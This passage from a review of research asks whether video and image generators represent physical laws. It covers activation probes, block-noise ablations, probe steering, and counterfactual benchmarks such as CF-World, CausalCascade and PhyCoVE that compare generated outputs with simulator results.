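That is hard to reconcile with the results in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026). Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues added random noise to simulated videos without trying to stay on the path. They still recovered a ball's speed and direction, as well as the strength of gravity, from three larger generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. Generators are trained on noisy videos of this kind, but a coarse reverse run may produce inputs unlike anything in training, which would disturb the activations for possible and impossible videos alike. If so, the path matters less than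 Esmati and colleagues think. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations against each other on the same videos.

Changing the number of steps doesn't settle the worry about rarity, because an unusual video is just as unusual after 100 steps. A better test would train a probe on one kind of video and try it on another. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) came close to this. They took thousands of videos from seven generators, which people had rated for physical common sense, added noise, fed them into CogVideoX-2B and trained probes on its activations. Within a single generator's videos, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.71. When they trained on one generator's videos and tested on another's, it averaged 0.54, barely better than guessing.

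A probe that detected physical violations should transfer between generators better than this, because a ball that falls upwards breaks the same law whichever program drew it. These probes seem to have learned mostly to recognize one generator's typical mistakes. Removing a rough measure of general picture quality from the activations hardly changed the AUC, so picture quality does not explain the signal. A weak signal can still be useful. Tang and colleagues started four videos at once in CogVideoX-2B and dropped the worst-scoring partway through. The results were as physically consistent as those from finishing all four and keeping the best, and took 37% less time.

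The objection about rarity is weaker for speed and gravity, because a slow ball is no more unusual than a fast one. Kneifl and colleagues also checked that their probes did not depend on one setting by simulating 200 videos each of a rolling ball, a collision and a throw. They fitted one set of probes to the average of the whole clip and another to the 1–2% of patches on and around the object. For gravity in Wan 2.1, the whole-clip probe reached an R² of 0.13 and the object probe 0.92. No single frame shows how strong gravity is, so the network must combine several frames and store the result where the ball is.

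They then changed the floor, swapped the ball for a can, moved the camera or added more balls. The original probes' predictions were on the wrong scale, often by a wide margin, but mostly in the right order. After the team corrected the scale using ten videos from the new setting, the object probes reached a median R² of 0.88 in Wan 2.1 and 0.91 in CogVideoX-1.5, but only 0.30 in Open-Sora 2.0. Whole-clip probes failed almost completely when the floor changed, with a median R² of 0.03. Esmati and colleagues also averaged over the whole clip, so their plausibility probes may likewise depend on the scenes they were trained on.

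### The model's own preview

The claim that a generator knows more than it shows needs a comparison with what it shows. At every denoising step, a diffusion model implies a preview of the finished result. Since the noisy input is x_t = a_t·x + b_t·ε, the network's noise estimate ε̂ gives

x̂ = (x_t − b_t·ε̂)/a_t.

The preview comes from the activations and the model's inputs, so together these contain at least as much information as the preview. A probe may do better on the activations only because the information is easier to extract from them. Ghorbani therefore asked whether the activations add anything to an equally careful reading of the preview.

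He used MDM and MotionDiffuse, two diffusion models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human skeleton. Their previews consist of body positions, so he could calculate balance, flight and the rate at which a jumping body falls. A fifth of the way through generation, he tried to predict these properties of the finished motion. The table gives R² for one version of MDM. "Tuned" means he chose the best of several linear and non-linear probes, using the same procedure for every input.

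| Source of the prediction | Balance | Fall rate in jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated directly from the preview | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Tuned probe on the preview | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Tuned probe on one layer | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Tuned probe on both | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The first two rows look like the hidden knowledge Ghorbani had set out to find. But when he reads the preview properly, adding the layer doesn't improve the prediction of balance. The same is true for predicting whether the body is in flight. To check that the method could detect a gain, he planted an artificial signal in the layer worth 0.005 in R² for balance, and the probes detected it.

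The fall rate is a real exception. The layer adds 0.08 to the preview's R², so MDM's activations contain something about the coming fall that no probe could find in the preview. The advantage is below 0.02 by the time generation is 60% complete. In MotionDiffuse, the advantage was smaller and failed at least one check.

Skeletons are far simpler than videos, so this doesn't refute Esmati and colleagues. But neither they nor Kneifl and colleagues compared their probes with an equally careful reading of the generator's preview, which Ghorbani proposes as the next experiment. Until someone does that, it is safer to say that physical information is easy to read in the video models' activations than to say it is hidden there.

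### Adding noise to one block at a time

Esmati and colleagues also wanted to know which blocks affect the physics of a generated video. They took one block at a time and added noise to its output h at every denoising step:

h̃ = h + α · σ(h) · ε.

Here σ(h) is the typical spread of the activations, ε is random noise, and α was 0.5. They then ran the resulting video backwards through the undamaged model and gave its activations to the plausibility probes. The score ψ is the probe's output for "impossible" minus its output for "possible", and the effect of damaging block b is

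Δ_b = ψ(damaged) − ψ(undamaged),

for two videos from the same starting noise. A positive value means that the damage made the video look less plausible to the probe.

Esmati and colleagues averaged the effect of damaging blocks in WAN-1.3B over 180 scenes. Damage to the early blocks had the largest effect, peaking around blocks 3 to 5, whereas plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30. The first few blocks also had the largest effect in CogVideoX-2B. In LTX-2B, the early and late blocks mattered more than the middle ones, where plausibility was easiest to read. The researchers infer that the networks establish physical structure early and pass it on until it becomes easy to read.

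A simpler explanation is that noise in an early block passes through every later block and can spoil the whole video, including its textures, outlines and motion. The probes were trained on clean videos of possible and impossible events. Nobody knows how they classify a garbled video of a possible event, but they might well label it impossible. An independent check would help, such as counting how many objects vanish in the damaged videos or testing whether the same noise leaves something unrelated to physics intact.

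Even with such checks, the experiment could not show that the model uses a physical variable. Random noise does not set the ball's speed, or any other variable, to a chosen value, so the experiment can show at most that the model needs the block to produce a plausible video. That would not meet Li and colleagues' causal condition, which requires the output to change in the way that the changed variable implies. Esmati and colleagues accept that their causal evidence is only partial.

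Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention between nearby patches and frames in V-JEPA 2, in the part of the network where plausibility becomes readable. They also tested object recognition in still pictures, the kind of control that the noise test lacks. One version of the intervention cut accuracy on IntPhys from 78.3% to 51.9%, but cut object recognition only from 33.7% to 30.3%. So the damage was fairly specific to events over time. The result still concerns what a probe can read, because the encoder doesn't generate video.

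### Steering with a probe's own direction

In a more targeted experiment, Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear plausibility probe at layer 5 of VideoMAE, where its accuracy was 70%, and then added a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to the activations. For 72 test videos, this moved the probe's estimated probability that a video was impossible to 1 or 0, depending on the sign of the multiple.

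This outcome follows from arithmetic. The probe computes w·z + b. If we replace z by z + αw/‖w‖, the result is

w·z + b + α‖w‖,

so a large enough α produces any verdict we like, even if w is meaningless. Alam also reports that the effect disappears when he adds the vector after layer 5, and takes this as a sign that the physics is located there. But he measured the effect at layer 5, and nothing added later in the network can change an earlier layer. The experiment would need a result further on, such as a prediction by VideoMAE about the hidden part of a video.

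Joseph and colleagues found that when they moved V-JEPA 2's activations along a single probe direction, the decoded direction of motion missed its target by more than 80 degrees. They got within half a degree only by changing dozens of dimensions together. They also found that the directions in activation space for motion and for plausibility hardly overlap. A physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates how objects move, would use the same velocity to move a ball and to check whether its path was possible. Joseph and colleagues therefore argue that V-JEPA 2 has separate representations for separate tasks rather than a compact, reusable physical state. They warn that diffusion models may be organised differently.

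Kneifl and colleagues found 52 starting noises that produced videos of a ball rolling left, then pushed the activations towards "right" during the first quarter of the denoising steps. They could judge these edits from the finished videos, using a separate program to track the ball.

| Change | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "right" | 45% roll right | 35% | 31% |
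| Prompt asks for "right", no push | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push towards "left" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is much better evidence of use than the noise test, because the push has a meaning, the opposite push never sends the ball to the right, and the measurement does not rely on the probe. But the push is a crude edit. Pushing towards "left" should have changed nothing, yet the tracker classified the ball as rolling left in 77% of the Wan videos, and in only 50% of the CogVideoX-1.5 videos and 33% of the Open-Sora 2.0 videos. It found no clear direction in the rest, so the push itself must have spoiled many of them.

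Making a ball roll right instead of left changes its state but not the laws it obeys, so the edit doesn't test whether the model has a rule for the consequences. Kneifl and colleagues make a similar point about their probes, which detect physical quantities but not the laws that connect them. Gravity would be a better target, because a stronger pull should bend a thrown ball's path by an amount we can calculate, but they have not yet managed to steer it. Their accurate gravity probes use activations averaged over many patches, and when they tried an averaged vector on the rolling ball, it was either too weak to change the ball's direction or so strong that it ruined the video first.

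## Asking image generators to draw worlds with altered laws

Kneifl and colleagues could not yet change gravity inside a video generator, but users can request the change in a prompt. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CF-World, a benchmark for text-to-image models built from such prompts. The title refers to a parable about a turkey that gets food whenever the farmer comes, and expects it on Thanksgiving too. A generator that has learned only which appearances go together should make the same kind of mistake when a prompt changes the rules. An earlier video benchmark, *T2VPhysBench* (2025), also used prompts that describe violations of physical laws, and all ten generators scored poorly.

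### One bottle, three prompts

CF-World has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, based on laws that pupils learn in middle school. Each scenario has three prompts. In one scenario, the first prompt asks for a bottle of water at room temperature, which should be drawn as liquid. The second sets the melting point of water to 100 °C and states that the bottle contains ice. The third repeats the melting point and the bottle but doesn't mention ice, so the model has to work out that the water would be frozen.

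Lei and colleagues call the three levels factual, explicit counterfactual and implicit counterfactual. They place the ability they test at the top level of Pearl's ladder, but it is closer to the second level, intervention, because the prompt replaces one of the equations that govern the scene and there is no particular bottle whose hidden details, like the extra 2 cm of shadow, must be carried over.

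It is also hard to say where the effects of a new law should stop. If ice melted at 100 °C, a hand holding a bottle of water would freeze too. The team instructed Gemini-3-Pro, the language model that drafted the scenarios, to avoid any with several equally plausible results, and five members checked its drafts.

### Scoring the pictures

For each prompt, Gemini-3-Pro writes questions about three things: image quality, the expected result (liquid or ice), and whether the rest of the scene fits the law. A judge, itself an AI model that can interpret pictures, gives each a score s between 0 and 1. The picture's score is the weighted average

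S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

with a weight w of 1–3 for quality, 12–16 for the expected result and 7–9 for the rest of the scene. Suppose the weights are 2, 14 and 8. A beautiful picture of liquid water in answer to the second or third prompt scores 2/24, or 0.08. A bottle of ice next to a glass of liquid water scores 16/24, or 0.67.

The scores for altered laws become zero if the factual picture scores below 0.5, because a model that can't draw a bottle of water might produce something icy by accident. Lei and colleagues chose this threshold by comparing the judge with people, who marked whether the main subject was recognisable in 150 factual pictures. At 0.5, the judge and the people agreed on 94% of the pictures. Under this rule, a model that fails the factual picture in a fifth of the scenarios can't score above 0.8 on the altered ones, however well it follows the new laws.

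To check the AI judges, two people scored 1,000 pictures, half by Nano Banana Pro and half by the open generator FLUX.2-dev. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the two people was 0.85. Against their average score, it was 0.71 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.76 for a second judge, Qwen3-VL. Gemini-3-Pro's agreement with the two people was lowest on the explicit prompts, at 0.58. It was also much higher for Nano Banana Pro's pictures (0.84) than for FLUX.2-dev's (0.58), so small differences between generators' scores mean little.

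The judges' instructions also changed between levels. Qwen3-VL could give factual pictures a high score despite minor flaws, but for altered laws it was instructed to look for flaws and score harshly. Some of the fall in scores from the first level to the second may therefore come from the stricter instructions. Comparing the second and third levels is fairer because they share the same instructions and expected result.

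### The scores

These are Gemini-3-Pro's scores for eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Factual | Law and result stated | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Bagel-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Bagel | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
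| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The first three are closed commercial systems and the rest are open. When the prompt no longer states the result, Nano Banana Pro keeps 88% of its score and Qwen-Image keeps 61%. Nano Banana Pro also ranks first at every level when the judge is Qwen3-VL, which is not made by Google, so its lead is not only due to a Google judge favouring a Google generator.

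Lei and colleagues argue that strong knowledge of the ordinary world can make it harder for a model to draw a different one. They cite Qwen-Image, which beats FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts but loses to it when the law changes, according to scores from Qwen3-VL. When Gemini-3-Pro is the judge, FLUX.2-dev is ahead at all three levels, and the models with the best factual scores are mostly also the best at altered laws.

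Nobody seems to have published CF-World scores for the successors to these models. The closest recent evidence is from RISEBench++, an image-editing benchmark that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*. In its 100 counterfactual cases, a model must show the result of a changed rule or fact, or repair or create something impossible, such as an animal with the wrong anatomy. A case counts as solved only if the edit gets full marks for carrying out the instruction, preserving everything else and looking right. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved 72% of the counterfactual cases and 56.6% of the whole benchmark.

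Those figures can't be converted into CF-World scores. But Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, came second among the closed models with 54.6% and still scored highest on working out what an instruction requires, so the newest generators may not be far ahead of it on CF-World either.

### Symbols, rare pairs and missing nouns

Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the ten open models to find out why they fail, with Qwen3-VL as the judge. The first test removes most of the difficulty of drawing by using abstract symbols. Its 198 prompts cover 33 rules, each in its ordinary form and in several altered ones, such as gravity that points left, right or up. The second test removes the reasoning by asking for 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together and for matching pairs that often do.

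| Model | Ordinary rule | Altered rule | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-image | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Bagel | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules is a bigger obstacle than recombining familiar things, and the low scores in the first two columns support this. Those scores give less support to the idea that habit is the main problem. Most models do badly with both ordinary and sideways gravity, but if habit were the main problem, they should do well with ordinary gravity. The median model keeps about 88% of its score when the rule changes, and almost exactly the same share when the pair is rare. Janus-Pro-7B is an exception, losing more than half.

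For the third test, the team replaced the nouns for the unusual result in the explicit prompts with descriptions. "Ice", for instance, might become "a hard, clear, frozen solid". If the noun evokes a stock image, a description should help the model avoid it. All ten models improved, by 0.01 (Janus-Pro-7B) to 0.09 (FLUX.2-dev). The smallest gains are no larger than the variation between runs with different starting noise, but it is unlikely that all ten models improved by chance. A description also gives the model more detail about what to draw, which might help for reasons unrelated to stock images.

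Lei and colleagues infer two kinds of failure from these gains. They suggest that habits in diffusion models are tied to particular words, while habits in "unified" models, which both interpret and generate pictures, lie deeper and rewording has little effect. The gains hardly support this division, since the four diffusion models gained 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, and the six unified ones gained between 0.01 and 0.06.

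### What a score can come from

A generator that draws liquid water when the prompt calls for ice may be unable to render the unusual scene. The factual picture doesn't test this. In another CF-World scenario, for example, surface tension is infinitely strong, so the correct picture shows someone walking on the surface of a pool, which is different from drawing someone wading in it. A simple control would be a prompt that describes the result and leaves out the law.

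The failure may also lie in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image network. If it represents "melting point 100 °C" as little more than "water, hot", the image network never receives the new law. Or the image network may receive the law but still draw what was usual in its training images. Park and colleagues' result with small blue circles suggests another possibility, that the network could draw the right picture but the prompt doesn't elicit it.

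High scores are just as hard to explain, because a language model may work out the answer before drawing starts. Bagel is useful for testing this because it can run with or without written reasoning. The version with reasoning, Bagel-CoT (for "chain of thought"), first writes out what the picture should contain. Lei and colleagues compared the two versions over five sets of starting noise, again with Qwen3-VL as the judge.

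| | Factual | Law and result stated | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Bagel-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The researchers call this a marginal boost in their main text, but in an appendix they report a gain of about 66% on the last level, far larger than the variation between runs. Writing also helps when there is nothing to work out, with the largest gain in points on prompts that already state the result. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from turning a complicated prompt into a plain description. Some may also come from the threshold, which sets fewer of the other scores to zero when the factual pictures are better.

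*GIR-Bench* (2025), another benchmark of reasoning in image generation, describes Bagel and Qwen-Image as capable language models connected to a separate image generator through a lightweight interface. It suggests that the reasoning happens mainly in the language model. The same may be true of the top scorer, Nano Banana Pro, because it is built on Gemini 3 Pro.

Yang and colleagues' RISE-Agent divides image editing among separate models. GPT-5.1 works out what the edited picture should show, FLUX.2 Klein 9B and some ordinary drawing tools make it, and a third model checks the result. RISE-Agent beats most of the commercial editors in their benchmark, with no extra training of the image model. If it scored well on CF-World, that would not show that FLUX.2 Klein had learned what would happen if ice melted at 100 °C. Outsiders can't see how closed systems divide the work, so the scores of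 those systems are evidence about the whole system and not about what it learned from image-generation training.

### A comparison that would locate the knowledge

Some researchers have begun to separate the two sources by teaching only one part of a model something new. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) added new facts to the part that handles understanding, then tested whether the part that generates images could draw them. The models had trouble doing so unless they wrote out their reasoning first. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found similar trouble in both directions: when researchers changed a fact in one part, the old version tended to persist in the other. Knowledge in the understanding part therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the pictures.

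To find out what generators learn from the pictures themselves, one could train two with the same architecture, captions and frozen language model. One would train on simulated rooms with ordinary shadows, and the other on the same rooms with every shadow pointing towards the lamp. The captions would name the objects but never mention shadows.

If the second generator has learned a rule, it should draw reversed shadows for new objects and new lamp positions when the prompt states no law. It could only have learned that rule from the pictures, since the language model's training text describes ordinary shadows. Both generators would then receive prompts that state one law or the other, with written reasoning switched off.

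| | Harder law, if the habit comes from the pictures | Harder law, if it comes from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary shadows | Reversed | Reversed |
| Trained on reversed shadows | Ordinary | Reversed |

Only results from the second generator can distinguish the two explanations, and every existing image generator is like the first. Testing both generators on a law absent from their training data, such as shadows falling at right angles to the light, would show whether they can apply a new rule to the geometry of a room. Repeating all the tests with written reasoning switched on would measure how much the language model adds.

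### Shadows, reflections and supports

Image editing avoids some of these problems because the model receives a picture of the scene and the ordinary laws still hold. If someone removes a table, whatever stood on it should fall or disappear. The causality category of PICABench, the editing benchmark by Pu and colleagues, covers such cases, along with people or animals that react to something new in the picture. It is among the hardest categories, and Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 both scored 59% on it, compared with 73% and 74% on changes to a whole scene, such as a new season. Nano Banana Pro scored lower only on refraction, the bending of light through glass or water, at 57%.

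Pu and colleagues wrote each instruction in three versions: a plain command, one with a brief physical reason, and one with a description of the result.

| Editor | Plain command | With the physical reason | With the result described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 49% | 50% | 66% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 38% | 49% | 63% |
| Bagel | 39% | 45% | 59% |

As in CF-World, stating the result helps models more than stating the rule. Stating the rule made almost no difference for Qwen-Image-Edit, but it raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score by 11 points, so FLUX.1 Kontext could draw at least some consequences that the instruction left out.

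The improvement came with larger unwanted changes to the picture. Pu and colleagues found that describing the result made Bagel's squared error in the parts that should have stayed the same roughly 20 times as large as with the plain command, averaged over the whole benchmark. A counterfactual edit must show the right consequence and leave unaffected parts alone, so an editor that gets the consequence right by redrawing the room meets only half the requirement. Written reasoning, which helped Bagel so much in CF-World, raised its overall PICABench score only from 45% to 46%, and its causality score fell slightly.

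Video generators may supply some of the missing knowledge. Pu and colleagues had the video generator Wan2.2 animate about 105,000 generated pictures according to instructions such as tilting a vase until it tips over, then used the first and last frames as before-and-after pairs. Training on these pairs raised Qwen-Image-Edit's overall score from 58% to 62%, with gains of 8 points on reflections and 5 on causality, but its score for shadows and other effects of how light travels fell by almost 2 points. When they instead trained FLUX.1 Kontext on 400,000 pairs from real videos, it got slightly worse, possibly because real clips rarely show one change while everything else stays still. *PhyEditBench* (2026) compares ordinary image editors with editors that generate a video as a step toward the edited picture. In its examples, PhyWorld, one of the editors that generate video, does especially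 well on edits that defy physics.

### Changes nobody asked for

An image editor can also change things it should have left alone. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) tested this on 200 pictures containing Chinese text, such as street signs, receipts and screenshots. They drew a box around one piece of text in each picture, told five image editors to replace it, and measured the share of pixels that changed outside the box. This ranged from 3.5% for a version of Qwen-Image-Edit to 11.5% for Nano Banana.

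Some of the changes made sense in context. When asked to change a shop sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore", the editor also changed "Old Wang Special Noodles" on a distant menu to "Xinhua Special Noodles". Li and Chu treat such changes as signs that the model understands how things in the world are related.

Association explains the example better. Repainting a shop's sign would not change its menu. A change of ownership would change both, but a bookshop would probably not keep selling noodles. The editor changed the menu because menus usually match signs, much as an attribute direction built from averages can add wrinkles when it is used to grey someone's hair.

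For their main evidence, Li and Chu used CLIP's similarity scores to label each changed region as related or unrelated to the edited text. The total area of the changes fell steeply with distance from the box, by a factor of about 200 for Nano Banana, while the share of related regions stayed between 39% and 53%. They conclude that the related changes can't be mere leakage from the edit into its surroundings, since leakage should fade with distance.

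But they had set the similarity threshold at about the median for pairs of text regions, so roughly half of all regions would count as related even if the similarity scores had nothing to do with the edit. A constant share also means related changes become rarer with distance about as fast as unrelated ones, which is what leakage would produce. They also name Nano Banana as the strongest in world understanding, with 27.8 related regions per picture, after setting aside Seedream 4.5 because its changes were so scattered, but two of the remaining editors had more, with 29.0 and 36.2.

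A better test would compare text that names the same shop with unrelated text at the same distance, and check the wording of the changed text. Li and Chu describe control groups of this kind but base their argument on the similarity scores. They acknowledge that CLIP mostly captures visual resemblance and that they have not yet tested shadows or causal effects.

A side effect is right if it matches what the changed scene would really look like. A simulator can show how a changed moving scene would look, as the lamp photographs by Küchler and colleagues did for still rooms.

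## Comparing generated videos with a simulator's what-if results

A simulator calculates how every object in a scene moves, so researchers know exactly what a video of that scene should show. They can also change one thing, run the simulator again and get the true answer to a what-if question. A camera can't provide that answer because it records only what happened. Most benchmarks that re-run a simulator to test video generators date from 2026. An earlier experiment used a simulator in a simpler way, to test whether a generator can learn a law of motion from examples.

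### Balls in a flat world

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's suggestion that scaling up video generators is a path to simulators of the physical world. The researchers trained diffusion models on simulated videos of plain coloured shapes moving in two dimensions. In each video, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a thrown ball followed a curved path. Each model received the first few frames, enough to show the speed, and generated the rest. They then measured the speed in the generated video and compared it with the simulator's.

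Using a larger model and more training videos reduced the error at speeds within the training range. For constant motion, the error fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a larger one trained on 3 million. Measuring the speed in the simulator's own videos gives an error of 0.010, so there was little left to improve. The models failed at speeds outside the training range, and a still larger model trained on the 3 million videos did no better.

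Kang and colleagues then examined how the models broke the rule that a ball keeps its speed. After training on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4, a model tended to speed up slower balls. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, some slow balls reversed direction just after the opening frames. The researchers concluded that the models imitate the closest training case rather than apply the rule.

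The word "imitation" slightly understates the models' ability, because they were good at filling gaps. For the collision videos, the team left whole blocks of combinations of the two balls' speeds out of the training data. The models still predicted these collisions well if the training data surrounded the missing block, even if the block was large. Errors became large only beyond the outer edge of the data.

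To find out which features the model uses to match a new case to its training cases, the team trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square right after the opening frames. The training videos fit the rule that blue things are square as well as they fit the rule that objects keep their shape, and the model had learned the first rule. In another test, slow blue balls sped up because the blue balls in training had been fast, but no ball changed colour. Comparing the features in pairs showed that colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape, though size only slightly outweighed speed.

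Results were better for new combinations of familiar objects. The team used a simulator in which balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene template combined a red ball with four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 templates, and the team kept ten out of training. People judged how many of the generated videos looked physically abnormal.

| Templates in training | Abnormal videos, familiar templates | Abnormal videos, new templates |
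|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

When a smaller model trained on 60 templates was tested on the new ones, 24% of its videos were abnormal. More varied training data and a larger model therefore helped a great deal with recombining what the model had already seen, but not with new speeds.

Later work has mostly agreed. Esmati and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Huberman and others that also found larger video models imitating their nearest training example. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse when several laws applied one after another, because an error in position or speed after one event makes the next event wrong too. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply to both.

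### A test with two sides

Kang and colleagues compared each video with its one correct continuation. To test for causal structure, researchers need pairs of videos. Changing a cause should change its effects, but changing something irrelevant should leave the motion the same. The same requirement applies within a single scene, as with the lamp and its shadows.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, turned this requirement into two scores. They mark every place in the picture where something moves at any point in the video. From the simulator's videos with and without the change, they get three regions: S, where the change stopped the motion; A, where it started motion; and P, where motion occurs in both. The generator's two videos give the corresponding regions Ŝ, Â and P̂. The scores are

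Effect = (|S∩Ŝ| + |A∩Â|) / (|S∪Ŝ| + |A∪Â|)

Preserve = |P∩P̂| / |P∪P̂|.

Suppose a row of falling dominoes crosses ten squares of the picture, while an unrelated ball rolls through six others. Someone removes the fifth domino. The last six squares of the row should stay still, so S has six squares. The first four squares of the row and the ball's six should still show motion, so P has ten. Suppose also that the generator got the original scene right.

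| Generated video after the removal | Effect | Preserve | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0/6 = 0 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Nothing moves | 6/16 = 0.38 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Motion stops in four of the six squares | 4/6 = 0.67 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A generator that ignored the removal still gets 0.31 under an ordinary average. The harmonic mean, 2EP/(E + P), is zero if either score is zero, so a generator scores above zero only if both are above zero. Li, Xu and colleagues keep their scores separate, which shows which part the generator failed.

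### Removing a domino

The CausalCascade benchmark consists of 50 scenes built in the 3D graphics program Blender, with domino runs, seesaws, unstable towers and balls falling through boards of pegs. From these, the team made 2,832 variants, each with one object deleted, moved, resized or given a different mass, and simulated every variant separately. Nine open video generators received the first frame and a prompt that listed the objects and their masses but did not say what would happen. The team tested 225 pairs, using the same random seed for both videos in each pair to reduce differences due to chance.

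| Change | Variants | Pairs tested | Effect, worst to best model | Preserve, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 326 | 50 | 0.026–0.045 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Move | 747 | 50 | 0.023–0.053 | 0.11–0.29 |
| Resize | 290 | 50 | 0.018–0.055 | 0.10–0.30 |
| Mass | 1,469 | 75 | 0.011–0.036 | 0.10–0.27 |

Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, the best model on nearly all of these measures, failed to show the effects of some easily visible changes. In one scene, the team moved a domino out of line so that the chain would stop before a fork, but most of the dominoes beyond the fork fell in the generated videos both with and without this change. Dominoes in training videos usually all fall, so we would expect this from a model that has learned how domino runs look but not why each piece falls. In another scene, the team shortened a pillar, which should have made a platform collapse. The generated video did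 change, but the platform never collapsed.

The scores are harder to interpret because the models already struggle with the unchanged scenes. Wan2.2's region of motion in those scenes has an overlap of only 0.31 with the simulator's. A model that puts the motion in the wrong place can hardly put the change in the right place, and Preserve scores of 0.25 to 0.30 are about what we would expect from such a low overlap. Li, Xu and colleagues also examined 90 videos by hand to find the earliest error in each. In 84% of them, that error was an object changing, multiplying or vanishing, or an expected event failing to happen, rather than a wrong link between events. Some scenes may also have no single right answer. A tiny difference that the first frame doesn't show can send a ball left or right at a peg, but only the simulator's path counts as correct.

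More detailed prompts improved the events more than the motion. When the prompt described the entire chain of events, the models' average score on questions about what happened rose from 0.19 to 0.33, while the overlap of motion in space and time rose only from 0.04 to 0.07. Stating the outcome also helped in the tests of altered laws and image editing, but even when the prompt states the outcome, the model must still work out the motion that leads to it.

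### Changing a video that already exists

A first frame leaves out much that affects what happens next, such as how slippery a table is, but a video of the original event shows some of it. *PhyCoVE* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models a complete video and an instruction to change one thing, which makes its test closer to Pearl's third level. The original motion can reveal hidden details of the scene, as the extra 2 cm of shadow did, and the model should carry them over to the new video.

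The benchmark has 533 cases from 110 original videos, which show solid objects, elastic objects and liquids. Each instruction removes something, inserts something or changes a physical quantity, such as multiplying the mass of a yellow duck by 5.5. For 508 cases, the team re-ran a simulation from the state at which the change takes effect. For the other 25, they filmed a real scene before and after changing it by hand.

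The main score, counterfactual fidelity, measures how far the generated video moves from the original result towards the correct one. For a single number q, such as the distance a ball rolls, it is

CF = (q_generated − q_original) / (q_correct − q_original).

If a ball rolled 100 cm in the original and should roll only 40 cm after the friction increases, a generated distance of 92 cm scores 8/60, or 0.13. A negative score means the result moved the wrong way. Yue and colleagues limit scores to between −1 and 1, penalise overshooting, and average over the quantities that should clearly change. As a check, they scored compressed copies of the correct videos and of the original videos, which got 0.960 and 0.004 respectively.

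| Model | All cases | Remove | Change a quantity | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 0.134 | 0.336 | 0.019 | 0.136 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.126 | 0.354 | 0.003 | 0.070 |
| Wan 3.0 | 0.113 | 0.354 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| Kling 4.0 | 0.107 | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.173 |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.007 | 0.104 |
| Kiwi-Edit | −0.005 | 0.216 | −0.133 | 0.034 |
| OmniWeaving | −0.182 | −0.087 | −0.247 | −0.026 |

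The best model reproduced about one seventh of the physical change, and its score for removals overstates how well it did. In the simulated removals, six of the seven models scored at least 0.89 on the removed object but between −0.08 and 0.09 on everything else. They erased the object and left the others moving as if it were still there. In one case, a toy car stayed afloat after the model had removed the float beneath it. This is strong evidence against causal structure in these outputs, because the models carried out the visible part of the instruction, which shows that they had parsed it correctly.

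Results for changes of quantity are harder to interpret, since a model may have misinterpreted the instruction. One model, for instance, changed the colour of wine when prompted to change its flow rate. Timing was also a problem. Nine removals were supposed to happen partway through the video, but in 44 of the 63 results the object was gone before then.

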